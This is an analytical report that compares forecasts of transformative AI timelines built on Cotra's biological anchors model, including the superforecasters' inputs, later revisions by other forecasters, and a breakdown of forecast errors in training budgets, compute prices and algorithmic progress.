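Participants also gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each answer. The aggressive inputs combine the group's typical low estimate for hardware costs with its typical high estimates for spending and algorithms, and the conservative inputs do the reverse. FRI and Hadshar treat the two sets as the ends of a 90 percent confidence interval. But all the inputs being extreme in the same direction should be less likely than any one of them being extreme, so the true interval is probably narrower.

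Some of the differences from Cotra come from the wording of the tournament's question, which asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra accounted for big companies paying two to three times less. She had also raised her figure to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar by 2022, because a better chip had come out, large buyers got discounts, and developers were using about half of their hardware's capacity rather than a third. Her price trend includes savings specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which were irrelevant to the tournament's question. The longer-run disagreement is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will make computation much cheaper.

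One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article for price data, and so predicted future prices higher than those already available.

The algorithms row shows the only growth rate on which the superforecasters look more optimistic than Cotra, but the comparison is misleading. Their halving time of 1.6 years is slower than the 16-month trend on the same task. Cotra lengthened that trend because she expected slower progress on something as broad and poorly defined as transformative AI, while the main rerun makes no such adjustment.

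### The resulting dates

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The percentages are the probability that somebody can afford the training run by that year. Even the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give lower probabilities than Cotra's best guess at all three dates. The experts' median inputs are closer to Cotra's but give results similar to the superforecasters'. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs give a higher probability than hers, at 51 percent by 2050.

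Hadshar's companion post gives the superforecasters' median as about 2080 instead of 2090. But 2090 fits the model's probabilities better. They are about 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100, and a straight line between them crosses 50 percent in 2088.

### Why faster algorithms did not make up for small budgets

FRI and Hadshar trace most of the shift to the price trend and the growth of spending after 2025, with spending growth contributing the most. We can test this finding by putting Cotra's figures back into the log formula one at a time. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes a requirement of 1e35 FLOP and caps algorithmic improvement after 2020 at three orders of magnitude, the middle of Cotra's range of limits.

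| Cotra's figure swapped in | Date |
|---|---|
| None (superforecasters' medians) | 2086 |
| Spending doubles every 2.5 years | 2059 |
| Price of compute halves every 2.5 years | 2067 |
| Largest run costs $1 billion at the start | 2072 |
| A dollar buys 4e17 FLOP at the start | 2088 |
| Compute needed halves every 3 years | 2086 |
| All five | 2049 |

The first and last dates are close to the published medians, so the shortcut seems to approximate the full model well. Faster spending growth alone brings the date forward by 27 years, twice as much as raising the starting budget to $1 billion does. As in the 2016 run, a larger starting budget narrows the gap only once.

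Changing the rate of algorithmic progress makes no difference to the date, because at either rate algorithms reach the limit of three orders of magnitude long before a developer with slowly growing budgets can afford the training run. They reach it in about 2036 at the superforecasters' rate and in about 2050 at Cotra's. Without any limit, the superforecasters' inputs would give 2054, only five years later than Cotra's. The small budgets delay the date so much partly because of this limit, which Cotra chose and the tournament's questions did not cover.

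A robustness check in the rerun supports this. FRI and Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened the measured halving times by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' median gives a halving time of 2.7 years, which they found did not significantly change the results. In the hand calculation, the longer halving time wouldn't change the date with the limit in place, but would add 12 years without it.

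In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into a different compute-based model, built by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' range for growth in spending was 6.4 to 11 percent a year, against Epoch AI's 34 to 91 percent. Spending growth was the biggest driver of the difference in dates, as it had been with Cotra's model, with algorithmic progress close behind. Epoch AI assumed much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so here the superforecasters were more cautious about both spending and algorithms.

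### What the forecasters did not endorse

The 2090 date is the model's output from the superforecasters' inputs, not their own forecast. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median probability of 3.75 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, roughly a tenth of the probability the model produces from their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. That is a lower bar than Cotra's tenfold increase in the growth rate, so the disagreement is larger than the gap between the two probabilities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* says that participants would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, most notably her compute requirement.

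The survey is not a very firm guide to their views either, since small changes in wording seem to have changed their answers a lot. The same superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance of such growth by 2100, though the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. They also gave a 13 percent chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or cause a comparable transformation, would exist by 2070. Yet in the tournament they gave about a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2100.

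The tournament had no question on how much compute a transformative model would need, and the results depend heavily on that. FRI and Hadshar point out that the superforecasters' inputs are still consistent with very short timelines if one expects a low requirement. The difference between 2050 and 2090 therefore measures the effect of prices, budgets and algorithms only if one accepts something like Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement.

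### Cautious budgets after GPT-3

Many of the forecasters started from the cost of the largest training runs at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Those who gave higher figures instead considered what technology companies could afford or what past national projects had cost, as Cotra had done. She assumed that a company with a realistic prospect of transformative AI could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040, including about $100 billion on compute for the final training run.

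The low forecasts had sensible arguments behind them. One team wrote that the cost of the largest runs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while OpenAI's trend implied that a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021. Technology companies were also cutting costs. Recent work at DeepMind suggested that text for training language models was running short, and one forecaster concluded that GPT-4 would not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Others expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to reduce how much developers needed to spend, or thought that some of the recent spending had been for show.

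The slowdown these teams described was real, but they treated a pause of a few years as evidence about the next three decades. Even in the median forecast, spending grows at first, from $10 million in late 2022 to $35 million by the end of 2024, doubling about every 14 months. After that, the doubling time jumps to 8.4 years. On this path the largest run first costs $1 billion in the mid-2060s, and on the most aggressive path it does so around 2050.

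The spending forecast for 2024 was already too low when FRI published it, with almost a year and a half still to go. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the cost of the largest run, based on GPT-4, was $60 million. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, when the tournament closed it was still unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. The price forecast was also wrong, because the best hardware of 2023 already offered more FLOP per dollar than even the superforecasters' aggressive figure for 2024.

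The error in the starting budget is minor on its own. The $60 million was still inside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval, and correcting the budget brings the date forward by only about two years. The error matters more because it casts doubt on the growth rate, which FRI and Hadshar inferred partly from the same 2024 forecast. They found it striking that the tournament's figures had failed so quickly, since participants made them after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. But in mid-2023 it was too early to say which forecast would be closer. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the cost of the largest known training run, and she had become less confident of it after technology shares fell in 2022.

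The same group underestimated AI in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled at the time. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, while experts in the field gave 24.6 percent. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. These questions were about test scores and other topics rather than budgets, so they are indirect evidence here. Extending a trend also works only if the forecaster picks the right one, and OpenAI's curve had already failed by 2022.

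The tournament makes it easier to defend the hindcasts' assumption that spending grows by 3 percent a year from 2010 or 2016, which can look designed to make the model fail. In 2022, after GPT-3 and with Cotra's draft available to read, the superforecasters settled on 8.6 percent a year. That is much closer to 3 percent than to the 150 percent that a short extrapolation would have given in early 2016.

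## The 2020 inputs replaced by measured trends

The superforecasters' inputs made the model's median about forty years later. Most of the other people who changed Cotra's inputs after 2020 made it at least ten years earlier. Some of them replaced a guess with a measurement, but several also lowered the compute requirement, and the published medians don't separate the effects of the two changes.

The log formula can roughly separate them. With Cotra's inputs and a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, it gives 2049. The dates below, calculated by hand for this report, show the effect of changing one or more of those inputs. The calculations keep her ceiling on spending but, unless noted, omit her ceilings on algorithmic progress.

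### A slower fall in prices

Only Matthew Barnett moved the forecast later. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, he objected that Cotra had spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude but used single estimates for prices, budgets and algorithms, so her final probabilities left out uncertainty about those three. He also thought her price trend was too fast. The price of compute had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he expected it to keep halving every 3 to 4 years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits.

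Cotra knew about the slowdown but gave it limited weight because the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and a technical adviser had told her that Nvidia's newest chip, the A100, was substantially more powerful than its predecessor. Barnett found both reasons weak and thought there was about an 80 percent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

He did not calculate a new median, but his range for prices gives 2051 to 2054 in the log formula, two to five years later than Cotra's. He also suspected that slower hardware progress would slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have less computing power to test ideas. If prices halve every 3.5 years and algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, the formula gives 2058.

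One reader supported him by pointing out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. On those trends, a single leading factory would cost as much as world GDP by around 2080. Another reader replied that the price of compute for large AI training runs matters more than the price of computing in general, and that specialised chips and less precise arithmetic could lower training prices faster for a while. The second argument has held up better. Epoch AI later estimated that FLOP per dollar grew by 35 to 60 percent a year. Cotra's figure works out at 32 percent, so her estimate of this input was closer than her critic's.

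Barnett's point about uncertainty still holds, but a commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted that spreading out the inputs adds probability to the early years as well as the late ones. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same complaint about single values in 2022 and arrived at a much earlier forecast.

### Faster algorithms and a smaller model

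Hobbhahn's best guess had a median of 2036 and a 10 percent chance by about 2025, while Cotra's model had a median of 2052. He wrote that he had collected his disagreements first and would have argued for later dates if they had led there.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn (2022) | Hand-calculated date if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 2040 |
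| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2050 |
| Computation of the model, relative to the brain | 10 times | About a third | 2039 |

All three changes together give a median of 2035, close to the one he published. He also cut the combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors from 20 percent to 4 percent, but that barely moves the middle of the distribution, because the anchors that need less compute than the medium-horizon network have a combined weight of 35 percent in both versions.

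Algorithms and model size therefore matter about equally in his version. The fast end of his range for algorithms is the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition, which Cotra had lengthened. The smaller model is a judgement about how large a model is required. It has a large effect because a smaller model takes less computation to run and, with fewer parameters, also needs less training data. Making the model 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller reduces the training computation by about 2.7 orders of magnitude.

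Hobbhahn also gave a personal estimate of 2041 and an aggressive version with a median of 2032. In December 2023 he added a note that even the aggressive version now looked too slow and that his median was 2030 or earlier.

### Cotra lowers the bar

Cotra's own revision relied even more on the requirement. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. These figures were her overall judgement rather than the output of a new model run, and Epoch AI lists them separately from the model's.

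Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines in 2022 was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and automation made the field ten times faster, the same work would take one year. A model that only has to do AI research could also be smaller, and she thought developers could train it on shorter tasks.

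Cotra also no longer thought that the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons. She explicitly gave weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model would have a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her short-horizon network.

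The clearest correction among the other inputs was to the price of compute. Cotra decided that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar should have been almost ten times higher, but kept its growth rate. This correction alone moves the hand-calculated date from 2049 to 2044. She also wanted to replace fixed trends with a model in which profitable AI attracts more research funding and takes over some of the research.

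Cotra did not list a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons for shortening her timelines. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed that compute requirements halve every 2.5 years, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested one year based on newer data. Another reader replied that Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress on some language and game-playing systems than on image recognition.

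Two developments pushed Cotra's forecast later. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that the ideal amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, faster than she had assumed. Training this way takes less compute to reach a given level of performance, but Cotra's method starts from a given model size, and training a model of that size takes more data. A better way of training could therefore delay AI in her forecast, which some readers found odd. Writing almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she was also surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models.

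### Two changes to Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that included the feedback she had wanted. It tracks the share of tasks that AI could automate as effective compute grows. A task counts as automatable once organisations could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustments. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks requires two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 percent requires another four. As AI automates more tasks, investment rises and AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new model moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

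An author whom Astral Codex Ten names as John Crox updated the model in 2025. He started from 2040, the model's original date for AI that could automate the whole economy, and made two changes.

The first change was to the growth rate of effective compute, which was about 2.5-fold a year with Davidson's inputs. Epoch AI had measured annual growth of four- to fivefold in the physical compute used for training and about threefold in the efficiency of algorithms, or roughly twelvefold together. Algorithmic progress isn't a direct input in Davidson's model, so Crox adjusted the growth of research effort instead. Each doubling of research effort in the model yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so he made research effort grow 2.4-fold a year to get the threefold rate (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

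The second change lowered the compute required for full automation of AI research from Davidson's 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more compute.

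| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035. The central and conservative scenarios assume that growth slows, because he doubted that companies could keep increasing spending at the same rate past about 2030.

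The lower requirement moves the date further than the measured growth does, but the evidence for it is weaker. Crox admitted that the share of research AI can automate is hard to estimate from evidence, and that a true figure of 0.25 or 15 percent would change the result substantially. He cited tests by METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own. The best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours for the same tasks. These results are evidence that the models could do useful research work, but they don't measure what share of research AI can automate.

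In the full model, raising yearly growth from 2.5-fold to twelvefold brings the date forward by only five or six years, from 2040 to late 2034. A simple calculation gives a much larger difference. GPT-4 took about 3e25 FLOP to train, 10.5 orders of magnitude below Davidson's requirement. Starting from 2022, closing that gap would take until 2048 at 2.5-fold a year and until 2032 at twelvefold. This suggests that the full model's dates are closer together because slow growth gives AI many years in which to speed up its own development. With fast growth, there is less time for that to matter, and limits on spending may delay the date.

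### Was spending nearly right?

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on spending and the price of compute, but that their forecasts failed because they underestimated algorithmic progress. They had assumed about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured threefold. Epoch AI's numbers alone bring Davidson's model to late 2034. Alexander says that recalculating the model with them gives 2030, but that date also depends on the lower requirement.

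Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, against a real figure of 10.7. Cotra's inputs give about 2.4, which is the product of 1.41 from a budget that doubles every two years, 1.32 from a compute price that halves every 2.5 years, and 1.26 from algorithms that halve the compute needed every three years. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson. The 3.6 may be a slip, because Alexander gives the same figure for measured growth in physical compute. With the correct number, the forecasts were further below 10.7 than he says.

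The accuracy of Cotra's spending forecast depends on whether one scores its level or its growth. Cotra put spending in 2025 at $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* considered that too high, and Cotra herself had become less sure of it in 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Other runs that year may have cost more, but on this evidence her figure was too high by a factor of 2.5.

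| Input | Cotra | Measured | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million | 0.4 too high |
| Total algorithmic gain, 2020–2025 | 3-fold | 240-fold | 1.9 too low |
| Budget growth | 1.4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 0.25 a year too low |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year | 0.01–0.08 a year too low |
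| Algorithmic progress | 1.26-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 0.38 a year too low |

The error in algorithms is the largest on either measure, so Alexander is right about the ranking. But his view of spending holds only for its level. For growth, the error in spending is about two-thirds as large as the error in algorithms. It looks smaller in Davidson's model, where spending on training initially grows about 1.9-fold a year.

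Cotra's budget growth rate of 1.4-fold a year applies after 2025, while the measured rate of 2.5-fold comes from earlier data. For the years up to 2025, she assumed growth of about fourfold a year, which was too fast. Her rate after 2025 is too low only if the measured trend continues, in which case actual budgets will overtake her projection around the end of 2026 and the gap will widen every year after that.

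*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* explains that Cotra's slower growth rate followed from the budget she assumed for 2025 and the amount she expected companies to pay for the final training run by 2040, not from a separate forecast. If she had started from a lower budget and kept the same endpoint, the growth rate would have been higher.

Alexander also says that Cotra ignored the growing length of training runs, which he lists as a separate row in his table. In Cotra's model, run length is part of spending, because her budget covers all the compute for a run and running the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Counting run length separately may partly explain why spending looks so accurate in his version.

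A reader thought the essay gave ChatGPT too little credit for the rise in investment. Someone pointed out in reply that Cotra's forecast for the compute of the largest model in 2025 had been almost exactly right. That is a success for a forecast made in 2020, but getting one year's compute right is weak evidence about how fast budgets would grow afterwards.

### Would correcting algorithms have been enough?

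Astral Codex Ten claims that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current forecasts. We can test this with the log formula. The last column below restores a ceiling of three orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress after 2020, the middle of the range Cotra allowed.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | No ceiling on algorithms | Ceiling of three orders of magnitude |
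|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | 2049 |
| Budgets grow 2.5-fold a year | 2049 | 2049 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2033 | 2048 |
| Both | 2031 | 2048 |

Without the ceiling, the claim holds. Faster algorithms bring the date forward by 16 years, and faster budget growth adds only two more. Faster budget growth alone makes no difference because spending reaches its ceiling of 1 percent of GDP before 2049 with or without it.

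If Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress are kept, correcting the rate of progress moves the forecast only a year earlier. At threefold a year, algorithms would have reached the limit of three orders of magnitude by the spring of 2026, so somebody who had guessed the right rate in 2020 would still have forecast the late 2040s. Even her highest limit, five orders of magnitude, gives 2038. The large improvement that Alexander describes therefore requires correcting both the rate of algorithmic progress and the limit on it.

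The threefold figure is also less certain than the others. Crox mentions critics who think it comes from confusing making existing models cheaper with making new ones better, and his conservative scenario uses 1.5-fold. At that rate, the hand calculation without a ceiling gives 2042.

Alexander blames the slow rate on Cotra's main source, which measured progress in image recognition. Image recognition had become an easy task, and later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. But Hernandez and Brown had also reported halving times of between 25 days and six months on other tasks. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

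Another reader of the essay pointed out that a faster rate of algorithmic progress also makes the requirement depend more on which year the estimate is assigned to. Cotra estimated how inefficient the AI of 2020 was by comparing manufactured things with natural ones, such as solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Assigning the estimate to a year that is off by ten changes the requirement by one order of magnitude if algorithms improve 1.26-fold a year, and by almost five if they improve threefold.

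Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that one bad parameter explained the miss. He suggested that social pressure might have determined roughly what date seemed reasonable, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date about the same. Alexander replied that she could have adjusted little, because only one suitable study existed and most of her other inputs turned out about right. Ngo pointed to her 2022 revision, which found several ways to shorten the forecast without directly raising the rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that the model could have produced an earlier date, but it does not show that social pressure influenced the original one.

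Another reader recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to a more plausible value and getting a median of around 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes the harsher view that such a model can be useful in private, but that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. The hand calculations somewhat support this view, since two changes that looked minor in 2020, faster algorithmic progress and no cap on it, move the date by 16 years.

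## How much of the error comes from budgets, prices and algorithms

The hindcasts from 2010 and 2016 put transformative AI decades away, so we can't check their dates yet. But each also predicts how much compute a dollar will buy in 2025 and how much a developer will spend on the largest training run. We can compare those predictions with what happened and estimate how much of the error comes from each input.

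### The largest runs since AlexNet

Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, a 2025 language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of electricity, gives the same figure. The estimates of both FLOP and chip-hours rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

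In October 2026, Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gave a higher number, almost 1e27 operations, for the training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing that September. Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026) credits the figure to the New York Times. The figure is an outside estimate, since the big AI companies don't disclose how they train their systems, but it is plausible. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the speed xAI got from each H100, 100,000 chips would need about seven months for 1e27 operations, and OpenAI used a newer generation of chip.

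| Year | Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5e17 | $450 | 1.1e15 |
| 2016 | Google's translator | 6.8e21 | $1.2 million | 5.8e15 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3e23 | $4.6 million | 6.5e16 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | $60 million | 3.5e17 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5e26 | $490 million | 1.0e18 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Almost 1e27 | – | – |

The first two costs are based on Amazon's rental prices in 2010 and 2016. OpenAI hasn't published a cost for Astra, but at Grok 4's price per FLOP, Astra would cost a little under $1 billion. The comparisons below use Grok 4 because there are estimates of both its compute and its cost.

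Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost from Epoch AI's database and shows a similar rise, from under $1 million a decade ago to about ten times the cost of GPT-4 today. The figures are rough, though. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly affects the growth in compute, but it does affect prices. The same table puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP. If that model cost $400 million, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, a dollar bought only 1.6e17 FLOP in early 2025. That is about a sixth of what it bought for Grok 4, so at least one of those estimates is probably wrong.

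New models don't always use more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI had not yet learned how to use more compute effectively in the later stages of training, and that competition left it little time to do so. OpenAI's total spending on compute still rose, because the final run is a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Cotra's budget and the hindcasts count only the final run.

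### How much of the growth was spending

Between AlexNet and Grok 4, the compute in a leading training run grew by nine orders of magnitude in just under thirteen years. Three of the nine came from lower prices, as a dollar bought about a thousand times as much compute by the end. The other six came from spending, which rose from a few hundred dollars to a few hundred million.

Spending accounts for an even larger share of the growth in compute when the trend is fitted to many models. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the training compute of notable systems had grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2010. Epoch AI points out that subtracting the growth in GPU performance per dollar, 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, gives roughly the growth in cost, which makes spending more than four-fifths of the total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that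 since 2020 compute has grown fivefold a year and costs 3.5-fold, so spending accounts for a little over three-quarters.

The 3.5-fold figure is well above the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues measured from 2016 onwards, and the record runs suggest a rate closer to 2.4. Their cost rose about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and doubled each year from Google's translator to Grok 4. GPT-3 and the translator were probably unusually large for their time, which makes later growth look slower.

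Epoch AI ran into the same problem in 2023. Among "large-scale" systems released since late 2015, which used far more compute than was typical, cost had grown by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, less than half the rate for all systems. DeepMind's early Go programs were such extreme outliers that later systems looked modest in comparison. If the large-scale trend continued, a run would cost about $80 million at the start of 2030. If the trend for all systems continued, the most expensive run would pass 1 percent of American GDP in 2032.

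Epoch AI's best guess, based partly on judgement, was a budget of $380 million for 2025, with a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. That is about a fifth below the estimate for Grok 4. Three months earlier, the superforecasters had settled on $35 million for the end of 2024. So by early 2023, someone who studied the cost data closely could make a good short-range forecast of budgets. This conclusion does not extend to later decades. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, which would bring budgets to Cotra's ceiling in about 2040.

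Growth may already be slowing. If the estimate for Astra is right, the record only doubled in the fourteen months after Grok 4, whereas the trend of fivefold growth a year would have raised it more than sixfold. Sales of AI chips, measured by total computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

### Splitting the error in affordable compute

Affordable compute is the budget multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, so in logarithms the two errors add up to the total. The 2010 run with a laboratory's budget predicts that the largest run in 2025 will cost $15,600 at 1.2e18 FLOP per dollar, which buys 1.8e22 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 28,000 times as much. Dividing each real figure by the predicted one gives

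log₁₀(5e26 ÷ 1.8e22) = log₁₀($490 million ÷ $15,600) + log₁₀(1.0e18 ÷ 1.2e18)

or 4.4 = 4.5 − 0.1. A positive number means that the forecast was too low. The table repeats this original calculation for the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted largest run in 2025 (FLOP) | Total error (orders of magnitude) | From the budget | From the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, $10,000 | 1.8e22 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
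| 2010, $100 million | 1.8e26 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2016, $1 million | 4.3e22 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4e26 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.5e25 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the 2010 run with $10,000, the whole error comes from letting the budget grow with the economy, while real budgets grew a millionfold. The starting amount was high enough. Training AlexNet two years later took about $450 worth of computing at Amazon's 2010 price, so $10,000 would have paid for it more than twenty times over. AlexNet may not have been the largest run of its year, but it set off the boom.

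The forecaster who started from a supercomputer's budget made the same mistake about growth, yet came within a factor of three of the right answer for 2025, largely by luck. The forecast for the largest training run of 2020 was 1.6e25 FLOP, about fifty times what GPT-3 used. Real spending was far below the forecast in 2020 and happened to overtake it shortly before 2025.

The 2010 price forecast also did well partly by accident. It assumed that the price of compute would keep halving every 18 months. Hardware was half an order of magnitude behind that forecast by 2016 and about a quarter of an order behind in 2020, but had nearly caught up by 2025. Lower-precision arithmetic probably explains part of the recovery, since the hindcasts start from single-precision speeds. Other trends available in 2010 would have given worse forecasts of FLOP per dollar in 2025. A halving every two years would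 have been too low by 0.7 orders of magnitude, and Nordhaus's rate after 1980 would have been too high by 1.2. Both errors are still much smaller than the error in the budget forecast.

Prices matter more in the 2016 run, where they contribute 1.5 of the 4.1 orders of magnitude of error. The forecaster chose a slow trend, a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar every 12 years, because recent data supported it, but FLOP per dollar grew about 175-fold in nine years. The older trend that AI Impacts published in 2015, a tenfold gain every four years, would have given 1.0e18 FLOP per dollar for 2025, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. With that trend, the error shrinks to 2.6 orders of magnitude, all of it from the budget.

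The split also depends on the year of the comparison. Against GPT-3 in 2020, the 2016 run was too low by 1.3 orders of magnitude, with 0.7 from prices and 0.6 from the budget. Budgets became the larger source of error only after that. Hardware also improves unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, but almost all of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

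A forecaster in 2016 could also have overestimated the budget. Extending the 2.5-fold yearly growth visible at the start of that year gives a budget of $3.8 billion for 2025, almost eight times what Grok 4 cost. Combined with the slow price trend, this puts the largest run at 1.3e26 FLOP, only 0.6 orders of magnitude too low, because the high budget offsets most of the error from the price trend. Cotra's compute forecast for 2025 was nearly right for the same reason, since she expected twice the actual budget and less than half the actual FLOP per dollar.

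### Adding algorithms

Both hindcasts assume that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every three years. If algorithms improved faster than that, effective compute in 2025 exceeded the forecast by a larger factor than FLOP did. This third error, in orders of magnitude, is the difference between the actual and assumed rates of algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude per year, multiplied by the number of years.

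If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in language models, the difference is 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 5.7 over the fifteen years from 2010. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, the difference over the same period is 1.9 orders of magnitude.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Error since 2010 | Error since 2016 | Error since 2020 |
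|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a decade (small training runs) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Halving every 16 months (image recognition) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2.1-fold a year (reconstruction from experiments) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3-fold a year (published language models) | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold a year, then 16- to 60-fold from 2023 | 7.1–8.2 | 4.8–6.0 | 3.3–4.4 |

Budgets contributed 4.5 orders of magnitude to the error of the 2010 run and 2.6 to that of the 2016 run. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they contributed more than budgets in both runs. If they improved at the image-recognition rate, budgets contributed more than twice as much as algorithms. The two contributions are equal at about 2.5-fold a year, so Alexander's conclusion that algorithms were the main failure applies to these runs only if algorithms improved faster than that.

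The last column is included because the hindcasts convert Cotra's compute requirement from 2020 algorithms to those of their own year. Algorithmic progress before 2020 therefore raises the requirement and the effective compute by the same amount, so only progress after 2020 changes the gap between them.

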